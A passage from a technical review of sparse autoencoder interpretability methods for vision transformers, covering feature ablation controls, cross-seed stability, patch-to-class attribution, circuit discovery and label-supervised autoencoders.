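However, the edit isn't equivalent to removing the feature. Multiplying the head's weights for a coordinate by some factor has the same effect as multiplying that coordinate of every activation by the same factor. For example, if $d_j = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the activation $x = (3, -4, 0)$ is perpendicular to $d_j$. If the decoder directions are also perpendicular to one another, the feature's strength is zero and ablating it changes nothing, but the weight edit acts as if the activation were $(0.6, -1.6,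 0)$. The results show that recognizing churches depends on coordinates where the "church" direction is large, but they don't isolate the feature. Flovik also increased $\alpha$ until recognition failed, so the results are better evidence of what the edit can do than of how much the model normally relies on the feature.

Flovik proposes measuring reliance by the value of $\alpha$ at which the class's logit, without its bias, falls to zero. The prediction can change at a much smaller $\alpha$. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and its closest rival has 4, the correct class loses once its logit falls by more than 1 relative to the rival's. In the ViT, accuracy on a class typically dropped to 50% at a much smaller $\alpha$ than the proposed measure. A threshold based on the margin between the two logits would avoid this problem.

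Flovik's linear estimate of the threshold also failed for most ViT images, though it worked for most images with ResNet-18, a convolutional network. He suggests that ViTs have a more curved representation space. But the edit affects only the final linear layer, so curvature in earlier layers can't make a logit respond nonlinearly to $\alpha$. A simpler explanation is that $\alpha$ was so large that many of the factors $1 - \alpha|d_{jk}|$ would have been negative. The formula sets negative factors to zero, which the linear estimate doesn't account for.

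### A protocol for testing features

The following procedure combines these tests:

1. Divide the images into a selection set and a test set, each with enough examples of every class of interest.
2. On the selection set, choose features by attribution or by their top images, and group those that seem related. Settle all thresholds and strengths at this stage.
3. On the test set, subtract each feature from the original activations. Record the change in margin and the share of predictions that change.
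4. Do the same with random features that are active about as often and as strongly on these images, and with random directions of equal length.
5. Repeat the main ablations with average strengths instead of zero, and with the normalisation scale fixed.
6. Remove each group as a whole and compare the result with the sum of its single effects.
7. Report the results for each class, with the number of images.
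8. Train SAEs from several random seeds and repeat the procedure with each.

It is important to select features and measure their effects on separate images, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. If 1,000 features have no average effect, but sampling noise gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest estimate will be about 0.3. Measuring that feature's effect again on new images would give an estimate closer to zero.

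Results for each class matter because gains in some classes can cancel losses in others when accuracy is averaged. In ResNet-18, Flovik found a "tower" feature that was active on both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and most of this would not have been visible in overall accuracy.

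Subtracting a random direction tests whether a feature's direction matters more than an arbitrary one, but it doesn't match the feature's effect on layer normalisation. Suppose a centred activation has length 10 and contains a feature of strength 6, perpendicular to the rest. Removing the feature leaves a vector of length 8, which normalisation multiplies by 1.25 relative to the original. Subtracting a random direction of length 6, which is nearly perpendicular to the activation, leaves a vector of length about 11.7, which normalisation multiplies by 0.86. The other random control, removing another active feature of similar strength, matches the feature's effect on normalisation better.

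Equal length is also only one way to make two edits equally strong. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to change a language model's choice between "is" and "are" with edits that used the same features but differently calculated strengths. The original edit succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. An alternative edit of equal total length failed on 11 of those 175 and succeeded on one other input. When they instead matched how far each edit shifted the model's output distribution, the two edits agreed on every input. But on 24 inputs about gender agreement, matching the length separately at each word position gave the closest results. Matching by output makes little sense when the goal is to measure the size of the output change, so equal length remains a practical control for ablation. Small differences between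 an ablation and this control should still be interpreted with caution.

### Do the effects carry over to another SAE?

The last step of the protocol is necessary because the features that seem most important can change from one training run to the next, as they did in Delisle and Tan's language models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablation effects carry over in two frozen vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched them to the features of the other four by decoder direction. He then removed a feature and its match separately and compared the changes, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, in the encoder's output:

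$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

The sums run over held-out images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, it passes if the matched effect is in the same direction but half as large.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
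| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the agreement isn't an artifact of the test. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, most features had no equivalent in another SAE. Splitting one feature into several explains little of this, because even a fitted combination of all the other SAE's features raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345.

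If an effect doesn't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, the original ablation is still a valid measurement of what happens when the feature's vector is removed. But the claim that the feature is a natural unit of the model, rather than a product of one training run, fails.

Similar decoder directions aren't enough to establish a match, because two features can point the same way and be active on different patches. Li's alternative check compares what the two features add at the SAE's own layer. If $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' strengths across all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative error is

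$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.29, which exceeds the 0.25 limit, so the pair fails despite its high cosines. This check doesn't require running the later layers, and it correctly predicted the full test's outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

Li measured changes in the encoder's output, not in class logits. Two ablations can change the output differently and still have the same effect on the margin between two classes, so conclusions about a class may be more stable than conclusions about a feature. Flovik's results with ResNet-18 are consistent with this. Ten autoencoders learned different features, but suppressing each one's main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches in nearly the same way.

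## Can a feature be followed from image patches to the predicted class?

Researchers can trace parts of the path. Ablating a patch feature measures how much it affects the output, but doesn't show how the effect reaches the output. Along the full path, something in the image activates the patch feature, later attention and MLP blocks carry its information into the CLS token, and the classification head turns that token into class scores. Kim and colleagues' residual replacement model connects SAE features across all layers, but its published tests don't show that a small set of features reproduces the model's predictions. Circuits found without SAEs have passed stricter tests, but they contain thousands of parts that are hard to interpret.

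### Which part of the image activates a feature?

By the late layers, attention has mixed information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they call "despair". In one picture, it was most active on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere.

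For example, suppose an attention head reads a "pills" component of strength 5 from one patch and writes it as "despair" into the tokens that attend to that patch. If the floor token gives the pill patch 80% of its attention weight and the pill patch gives itself 30%, "despair" has a strength of 4 on the floor and 1.5 on the pills. Painting over the pills would remove "despair" from both tokens, but painting over the floor would leave the "pills" component in place.

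Han and colleagues' method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), maps how much each input patch contributes to a feature's strength at a given token. They call this map the feature's *effective receptive field*. To compute it, they work backwards from the feature's strength through the SAE encoder and the earlier blocks, at each step dividing the strength among the inputs that produced it.

Han and colleagues tested the maps with *patch insertion* on SAEs for the layers of CLIP ViT-L/14. Starting from a blank image, they added the original patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's strength recovered. It recovered faster when the patches were ordered by the effective receptive field than when they were ordered by the feature's own activation. Even features that were active in the expected place showed a modest gain. The paper presents these results only as a chart.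 A mostly blank image is also an unusual input, and the test measures what activates the feature, not whether the feature affects the predicted class.

Most features don't seem to have misleading locations. Han and colleagues inspected 100 features per layer by hand and found few before layer 9 whose most active patches didn't match the effective receptive field. The share of such features peaked at about 14% in layer 22, though with a sample of 100, the true share there could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%.

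Outlier tokens may explain some of these misplaced features, since large ViTs store information about the whole image in a few background patches. Checking whether the features are active mainly on these high-norm tokens would test this.

The effective receptive field is better for naming a feature, but an ablation still has to edit the tokens where the feature is active. Removing "despair" only from the pill patch would not change its strength of 4 on the floor.

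### Turning edited activations back into pictures

Gu and colleagues interpret a patch feature by changing its strength and decoding the result into a picture. They edit the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's activation, run the transformer's last block, and pass the resulting patch activations to a separately trained image decoder. In one case, the top-activating images suggested that a feature represented pale tail feathers, but it might also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white in the decoded picture, which supported the colour interpretation.

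To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a multimodal language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature. The model then had to choose which of two new images activated the feature more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each setting used 1,000 features with five pairs of images each, and the two images in a pair were similar overall.

| Evidence shown | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
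|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

Across four datasets and two backbones, including edits alongside the top and low-activation images raised accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or by 3.3 points when the model was given no low-activation images. If the pairs were independent, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the seven gains together are more convincing than any one of them. Ordinary low-activation images helped more than the edits, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points over top images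 alone.

The benchmark also leaves out features with more than 20% of their activation in the background, which probably excludes many features like "despair", whose top images are most likely to mislead.

### From patch features to a CLS feature

Gu and colleagues remark that patch edits often don't connect directly to predictions, so they also look for the patch features behind each CLS feature. Their patch SAE describes the activations entering DINOv3's last block, and their CLS SAE describes the CLS token leaving it. Let $f$ be the strength of a CLS feature, $x_p$ the activation of patch $p$, and $z_{p,k}$ the strength of patch feature $k$ there. The attribution score is

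$$a_k = \sum_p \big|\, z_{p,k}\; d_k \cdot \nabla_{x_p} f \,\big| ,$$

where the sum covers the patches that account for 80% of the total gradient length. Each term is the gradient estimate used for ablation, with $f$ in place of the margin. The absolute values prevent contributions from different patches from cancelling, but they also let a feature that suppresses $f$ rank as high as one that supports it.

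The scores identify patch features that affect $f$. Changing the top-ranked features altered the CLS feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked. The top-ranked features were stronger, so the edits to them were larger, but their effect per unit of edit was still about eight times that of the random features. Because the random features were active, they were a better control than a random sample from the whole dictionary.

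Weighting the gradient by activation matters because when Gu and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, 96% of the top 128 weren't active in the selected patches. But the weighting favours features that are strong everywhere. The same patch feature ranked first for all three CLS features they examined in detail, and it is active mainly outside the object. Measuring each feature's strength relative to its average would reduce this problem.

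To turn the attribution into a picture, they moved the patches along a weighted combination of the top features' decoder directions and decoded the result into an image. They compared this with moving the patches along the full gradient, for 128 CLS features, on five bird photographs each. The first pair of columns gives the change in the CLS feature inside the model, and the second pair gives the change after running the decoded picture back through DINOv3.

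| Size of edit, relative to all patch activations | Inside model: gradient | Inside model: 256 features | After decoding: gradient | After decoding: 256 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180.9 | 50.7 | 28.7 | 12.6 |
| 3% | 342.5 | 99.8 | −18.5 | 33.9 |

Editing along the gradient has a larger effect inside the model than editing along patch features, as expected, since the gradient is the steepest direction for small changes. At 3%, the gradient edit ruins the picture, while the edit along patch features still produces a picture that activates the CLS feature more. This suggests that the patch features represent visible properties. The change inside the model is more relevant to how DINOv3 computes the CLS feature.

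Gu and colleagues stop at the CLS feature and don't measure class logits. If we hold the normalisation scale and the rival class fixed, the remaining step is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_{p,k}} = \sum_i \big[(w_c - w_r)\cdot D_i\big]\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_{p,k}} + (w_c - w_r)\cdot\frac{\partial e}{\partial z_{p,k}} ,$$

where $D_i$ is the decoder direction of CLS feature $i$ and $e$ is the CLS SAE's reconstruction error. The term in brackets can be zero, as it was for the watermark feature in the horse example. Patch features might strongly affect such a CLS feature without changing the margin. Some of a patch feature's influence may also pass through the error, which no list of CLS features would show.

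### Learning the connection instead

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, learn the connection between patch features and image-level features from data. They train one SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's patch tokens and another with 2,048 on its image embeddings. They then fit a matrix $C$ that predicts the image-level strengths from the patch features' average strengths $\bar{z}$:

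$$\hat{z}_{\mathrm{image}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(C\,\bar{z}_{\mathrm{patch}} + b).$$

The entries of $C$ can't be negative, and about 99.5% are zero, which leaves an average of about 41 patch features per image-level feature. The prediction explains about 81% of the variance in the image-level strengths. The last stage of training also adjusts the patch SAE to make its features better predictors.

On Part-ImageNet, which labels parts such as heads and wings, the matrix's links between objects and their parts matched the true ones with an F1 score of 0.89. Links based on how often features occur together scored 0.71. A new linear classifier on the image-level features reached 78.4% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 80.2% of a linear classifier on CLIP's own embeddings.

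Benou and Riklin Raviv also suppressed patch features in chosen regions. Suppressing the "snake body" feature on the snake's body lowered the predicted class's probability by 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. But these edits pass through $C$ and the new classifier, not through CLIP's last block and text embeddings, so they test the substitute model rather than CLIP itself.

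A learned link can also reflect correlation alone. If most hens in the training images appear in netted coops, $C$ may connect a "net" feature to a "hen" feature even if CLIP's attention never carries information about the netting into the CLS token. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking gradients from the original network. To check $C$, one could ablate a patch feature inside CLIP and see whether the image-level features change as $C$ predicts.

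### Linking features across every layer

Kim and colleagues trace features further back with their residual replacement model. They train SAEs at every layer of three Base-size models (a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP) and write each activation as a sum of features plus the SAE's error. They then average each feature over all tokens, which makes the result small enough to read but discards where in the image a feature is active and which token passes information to which.

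For a feature with strength $u$ in one layer and a feature with strength $v$ in the next, the weight of the link is

$$I(u \to v) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,(u - \tilde{u}),$$

where $\tilde{u}$ is the median of $u$ over the dataset and $m$ is the logit of the class minus the mean logit of all classes. Subtracting the median gives little weight to a feature that has nearly the same strength in every image. Kim and colleagues pick the features in the last layer that matter most for $m$, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer. The result is a *circuit*, a set of components meant to account for one output.

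For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, for example, the early layers of the circuit contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6, features for round fruits at layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method accounts for attention and MLPs only through their gradients. Despite its name, it doesn't replace these components with anything simpler. Ordinary ViT gradients are noisy, so the method uses a corrected version that changes how gradients pass through attention and normalisation.

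*Faithfulness* is the share of $m$ that remains when the model keeps only the circuit and every other feature takes its median value. An empty circuit scores 0% and the full model 100%. The averages over 1,500 ImageNet images are:

| Components kept | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
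| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features clearly work better than neurons here, but the 94.1% is an average over circuit sizes up to the whole dictionary, whereas the Granny Smith diagram shows three features per layer. A circuit can also include the SAE's errors. The figure therefore doesn't show that a readable circuit keeps 94.1% of the model's accuracy. It can also miss a change of prediction, because $m$ compares the class's logit with the mean logit. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, its rival 9, and the mean is 0. If a circuit gives 9.4, 9.6 and 0, and an empty circuit has an $m$ of zero, faithfulness is 94%, but the prediction changes to the rival. Kim and colleagues don't report the circuits' accuracy.

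In the supervised ViT, ablating a circuit's features at one layer reduced its features in later layers by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The selected features therefore influence one another across layers, although random ones do too.

The best evidence that a circuit can reveal what the original model uses comes from removing misleading features. For each of seven classes, Kim and colleagues used the circuit of a single image to find one misleading feature, such as graffiti for the freight car class, and removed it from the ViT. They measured how often the model gave a real member of the class a higher score than an image with only the misleading object, such as graffiti without a freight car. This rate rose from 85.4% to 90.4%, close to the 91.7% achieved by a method that analyses all the training images of a class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.9% to 84.8%,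 but the seven classes make up 0.7% of its images, so accuracy on those classes could have fallen by more.

### Replacing the MLPs

Chatzoudis and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders do replace part of the computation. They predict the output of the MLP at layer $j$ from the sparse codes $z_i$ of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W_{i \to j} .$$

The transcoders replace MLP outputs and leave attention unchanged. On three datasets, they explained between 85% and 95% of the variance in those outputs, averaged over layers. As on CIFAR-100, replacing the MLP outputs for only the CLS token lowered accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, replacing the outputs for all tokens in all 12 blocks lowered B/32's accuracy from 80.42% to between 60.26% and 71.60%, depending on the method used to keep the code sparse. B/16's accuracy fell from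 84.34% to between 70.78% and 83.12%.

Using earlier layers doesn't improve accuracy much. With B/32, ordinary transcoders, which read only the current layer, kept 70.10% when they replaced everything, while the comparable cross-layer version kept 68.90%. The cross-layer version's advantage is that its output is a sum with one term per source layer, so Chatzoudis and colleagues can measure how much each layer contributes to the final MLP's output.

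Each term's score is its share of the reconstructed output. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring layer's term from the final MLP lowered B/32's accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four terms gave 80.56%. On COCO, removing the top term lowered performance by only 0.28 points. A term can thus make up much of the reconstructed output with little effect on the predicted class, so the gap between reconstruction and task performance also appears between layers. Removing a randomly chosen layer's term would be a useful control. Following a single feature would require splitting each term further.

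### Class circuits without SAEs

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) looks for circuits in a ViT's own components. The study mainly compares ordinary and pruned ViTs, but its method sets a useful standard for SAE circuits. The model, DeiT-III B/16, was trained on ImageNet labels and has 74,160 nodes, including attention queries, keys and values for each head, hidden MLP units, and coordinates of the layers' intermediate outputs.

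For each class $c$, Zhang learns a mask value $m_i$ for every node. Nodes with positive values stay, and the others take their average activation at the same token position. Training minimises

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big((\ell_r, \ell_c),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(m_i),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $\ell_c$ is the masked model's logit for the class, $\ell_r$ is the highest logit among the other classes, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The second term penalises large circuits. The target $y$ is one if the full model predicts the class, even when that prediction is wrong. Training on the true labels would instead reward a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes. The first term depends on the difference between $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$, so, unlike Kim and colleagues' $m$, it takes the strongest rival into account.

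Removing nodes usually shrinks an activation, and layer normalisation then enlarges whatever is left. A circuit could exploit this to reach the right answer in a way that the full model doesn't. The *LayerNorm clamp* prevents it by dividing by

$$\max(s_{\mathrm{full}},\, s_{\mathrm{masked}}),$$

the larger of the scales in the full and masked models. In the earlier bird example, removing the background made layer normalisation enlarge the beak's contribution to the margin about fivefold, from 1.2 to 6.1. The bias of −0.5 isn't rescaled, so the margin came to about 5.6 instead of 0.7. With the clamp, it stays at 0.7.

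The trained circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of images from a balanced test set, while random circuits of equal size reached at most 67.9%. To compare models fairly, Zhang trimmed each circuit to a common level of agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa corrects for chance, and 0.69 corresponds to about 85% agreement when chance agreement is 50%. The trimmed circuits for the unpruned DeiT-III contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000.

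The absolute size depends heavily on the method. Averaged over 20 classes, it fell from 20.6% to 7.5% as the penalty $\lambda$ grew fourfold. Even 7.5% is more than 5,000 nodes, too many to inspect one by one.

### Repairing a damaged class

Zhang then checked the circuits with a test that wasn't part of their training. Pruning 70% of the model's weights without retraining harms some classes much more than others. If a circuit contains what its class depends on, restoring the pruned weights that connect its nodes should undo the harm to that class.

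Restoring these weights undid 93% of the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%, as did restoring weights outside the circuit with similar pruning scores. Accuracy on American alligators, which had fallen from 92% to 48%, returned to 92%. With a second pruning method, restoring the circuits' weights undid 81% of the drop.

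A stricter control restored weights that matched the circuit's exactly by layer and range of pruning scores. Restoring the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring the matched weights undid 8%. This is strong evidence that the circuits contain connections that matter for their classes. It doesn't show that every node in them is necessary, or that a person could understand what the nodes do together.

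### What an SAE-based account would have to match

SAE features could improve on these circuits by being fewer and easier to interpret. To show this, researchers would need to report how often a circuit of a given size makes the same decision as the full model on new images, with the strongest rival included and the LayerNorm clamp in place. An average over all sizes can't show whether a circuit small enough to read is also accurate.

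A fair comparison has to count the size of the dictionary and any SAE error that the circuit keeps, as well as the number of features in the circuit. Dictionary size matters because a dictionary with a feature for almost every image would have tiny circuits that explain little.

Scores for single features can't replace these tests. Zhang also measured how class-specific the most active SAE features were in a pruned model and an unpruned one with the same fine-tuning. Across 100 classes, changes in class specificity showed no clear relation to changes in the size of the class's circuit.

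A version of the repair test would also work for SAE features. One could damage the model by pruning, run the same image through the original and damaged models, and reset only the circuit's features to their original strengths:

$$x_{\mathrm{repaired}} = x_{\mathrm{damaged}} + \sum_{j \in S} \big(z_j^{\mathrm{original}} - z_j^{\mathrm{damaged}}\big)\, d_j .$$

If the decision depends on the features in $S$, resetting them should restore much more of the margin than resetting the same number of other features that pruning changed by similar amounts.

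## Does putting the task into the autoencoder's training solve the problem?

Adding a signal about the task to an SAE's training can narrow the gap between reconstruction and task performance, but whether the features explain the frozen model better depends on where the signal comes from. If it comes from the model's own outputs, the SAE learns to keep what affects those outputs, though its reconstructions may lead to them through different internal computations. Features trained with class labels or named concepts may track the correct answer even where the model gets it wrong or relies on other information. A third approach keeps the reconstruction loss but weights some errors more heavily.

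### Matching the model's outputs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, developed *end-to-end* SAEs for language models. During training, they splice the reconstruction into the frozen model at layer $l$ and compare the new output probabilities $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. With $N$ for the number of layers and $x^{(k)}$ for the activation at a later layer $k$, the losses are

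$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\mathrm{ordinary}} &= \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \\
L_{\mathrm{end\text{-}to\text{-}end}} &= \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \\
L_{\mathrm{downstream}} &= \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{N - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

In the bird example, leaving out the background feature adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the beak adds 4. With the normalisation scale fixed and only the two species as classes, leaving out the background gives a KL divergence of 0.004, while leaving out the beak gives 0.176. An end-to-end SAE would therefore keep the beak first.

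Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 features halfway through GPT-2 Small. These three increase the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts when spliced in:

| Training loss | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one. At equal L0, both new losses cut the damage to the model by more than half. The new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but extra computation doesn't fully explain their advantage, because a larger dictionary or twice as much training data didn't noticeably help the ordinary SAE. At similar L0, the downstream and ordinary SAEs had the same average automated interpretability score.

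### The same answer by another route

Two activations can lead to the same output in different ways. Suppose again that a later unit computes $\min(1, a+b)$ from a "comb" and a "feathers" feature. In a photograph with $a = b = 1$, an end-to-end SAE can drop the "feathers" feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the unit's output at 1. A researcher who looked only at the dictionary would conclude that the model recognises this hen by its comb alone. An SAE at an early layer might even learn a feature that adds the final "hen" direction to the activation, so that the later blocks no longer need to compute it.

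Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem. Their end-to-end SAE reproduced GPT-2's outputs well, but at every later layer its activations were much further from the originals than the ordinary SAE's were. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different features, which suggests that many dictionaries produce nearly the same outputs. Training with the downstream loss largely fixed both problems: the SAEs' errors in the later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE, and their features were similar across seeds.

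A cheaper remedy is to start with an ordinary SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains on squared error first and then briefly fine-tunes on squared error and KL divergence together. In each batch, it multiplies the KL term by

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL divergence} + 10^{-8}},$$

so that the two terms are equally large. For language models, this did slightly better than full end-to-end training while keeping most of the speed of ordinary training. Fine-tuning on the KL term alone made the reconstructions worse.

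Training on the outputs makes the splice test weaker evidence, because the SAE now optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. Braun and colleagues accept this, arguing that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the model's performance. That is reasonable when comparing dictionaries, but a good splice score can't rule out that the spliced model computes its output differently from the original. Comparing the two models' activations in later layers and running ablations in the original model are more independent checks.

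### What would change in an image classifier

The experiments with GPT-2 and a smaller language model don't show how much a ViT would gain. A gain is plausible because adding a classification loss greatly improved accuracy at the same reconstruction error in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments on pixels. But an image classifier's output contains far less information than a language model's, which assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of next tokens.

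With ten classes, the predictions depend on only nine differences between logits. If the SAE sits just before a linear head and is trained only to match the output and stay sparse, it can do both with about one feature per class. Such a dictionary would reproduce the predictions but reveal almost nothing about the evidence behind them. The downstream loss doesn't help at this position because there are no later activations to match, so the SAE still needs a reconstruction term.

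Confident predictions cause another difficulty. If a classifier gives one of two classes the probability $p$, a small change $\Delta M$ in the margin produces a KL divergence of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p\,(1-p)\,(\Delta M)^2 .$$

At $p = 0.99$ this is about 25 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. End-to-end training would then do little to preserve the evidence for images that the model classifies confidently, which are often the clearest examples of a class. Matching the margins directly would avoid this problem.

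### Assigning features to classes

*ClasSAE* introduces a method that uses class labels instead. The method trains the SAE together with an *affinity matrix* $M$, in which $M_{ic}$ is a number between zero and one that links feature $i$ to class $c$. Each feature has a budget, the sum of its row. Training can move budget from one feature to another, but the total stays fixed, at an average of 40 classes per feature in the main experiments. Without this limit, the matrix could link every feature to every class. A feature for whiskers might use a large budget to link to many animal classes, while a feature for Siamese cats might need a budget of only one.

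For an image with $k$ active features, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i p_i\, M_{ic},$$

where $p_i$ is a smooth version of the TopK choice, close to one for active features and close to zero for the rest. If eight features are active and the matrix links six of them to "hen", the score for "hen" is 0.75. The *agreement loss* is the cross-entropy between these scores and the true label, and the method adds it to the reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.2. Because $p_i$ is smooth, the gradient also reaches the encoder. Training therefore changes which features are active on an image as well as which classes the matrix assigns to them.

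The study trained SAEs with 16,384 features on ImageNet embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14, aiming for about 380 active features per image. It classified images by their highest class score, without training a separate classifier. For ordinary SAEs, it computed a matrix after training from how often each feature was active in each class. The last three columns show *targeted probe perturbation*, which removes the 20, 200 or 600 features most closely linked to a class. The score is higher if this harms a probe for that class more than probes for other classes.

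| SAE | FVU | Live features | Accuracy | 20 removed | 200 removed | 600 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.027 | 71% | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| TopK | 0.030 | 46% | 61.1% | 0.423 | 0.304 | 0.067 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.101 | 67% | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE with BatchTopK | 0.090 | 100% | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE with L1 penalty | 0.136 | 100% | 79.9% | 0.011 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
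| ClasSAE with shuffled labels | 0.023 | 52% | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |

Labels clearly shape the dictionary. Every feature is live with true labels, and shuffling the labels reduces class predictions to chance. The matrix also agrees well with one computed independently on validation images. Using labels worsens reconstruction, however. With BatchTopK, the FVU rises from 0.027 to 0.090.

The accuracies exaggerate the benefit. BatchTopK's 0.2% doesn't mean that its code has lost the class, because Olson and colleagues reached 81.85% on ImageNet with a linear classifier on ordinary SAE features from CLIP. The scoring rule ignores how strongly each feature is active, and the large gap between BatchTopK and TopK suggests that the rule works badly with some of the matrices computed afterwards. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty comes within three points of ClasSAE with BatchTopK.

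The removal scores also depend on how many features are removed. ClasSAE does worst when only 20 are removed and best when 600 are, because it spreads each class over more features. With every SAE at its best setting, ClasSAE's lead shrinks, with a score of 0.517 against 0.465. Anyone who wants a short list of features for a class may be better off with an SAE trained without labels.

A second experiment used patch tokens from DINOv3 and gave every patch the label of its whole image. In a picture with a Siamese cat and a terrier, features linked to each animal's class were active on that animal. The result is appealing because no one had labelled the position of either animal, but the paper presents it only as an example.

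### What the affinity matrix measures

*ClasSAE* also proves what the best affinity matrix looks like for a simpler version of the loss, with a fixed encoder and the same number of active features for every image. The matrix links feature $i$ to class $c$ when their *pointwise mutual information*,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i, c) = \log \frac{P(i \text{ active} \mid c)}{P(i \text{ active})},$$

exceeds a threshold, which is lower for common features. If a feature is active on 80% of hens and 2% of all images, its PMI with "hen" is $\log 40 \approx 3.7$.

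This formula contains labels and activity but no logits. The matrix therefore records whether a feature predicts the label, and a high entry doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The experiments don't show this either, because the removal tests measure new probes and a new classifier trained on reconstructed embeddings, not CLIP's own zero-shot predictions.

### When the model looks at the background

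An artificial example shows how labels can mislead. Suppose a frozen model classifies pictures as "waterbird" or "landbird", and its activations contain a "duck" feature of strength 2 and a "water" feature of strength 4. Each is zero when what it represents is absent. The dot products with the class-difference vector are 0.25 for "duck" and 0.5 for "water", and the bias is −1. A positive margin means "waterbird".

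| Picture | Duck's contribution | Water's contribution | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Waterbird |
| Duck on land | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Landbird |
| Sparrow on water | 0 | 2 | 1 | Waterbird |
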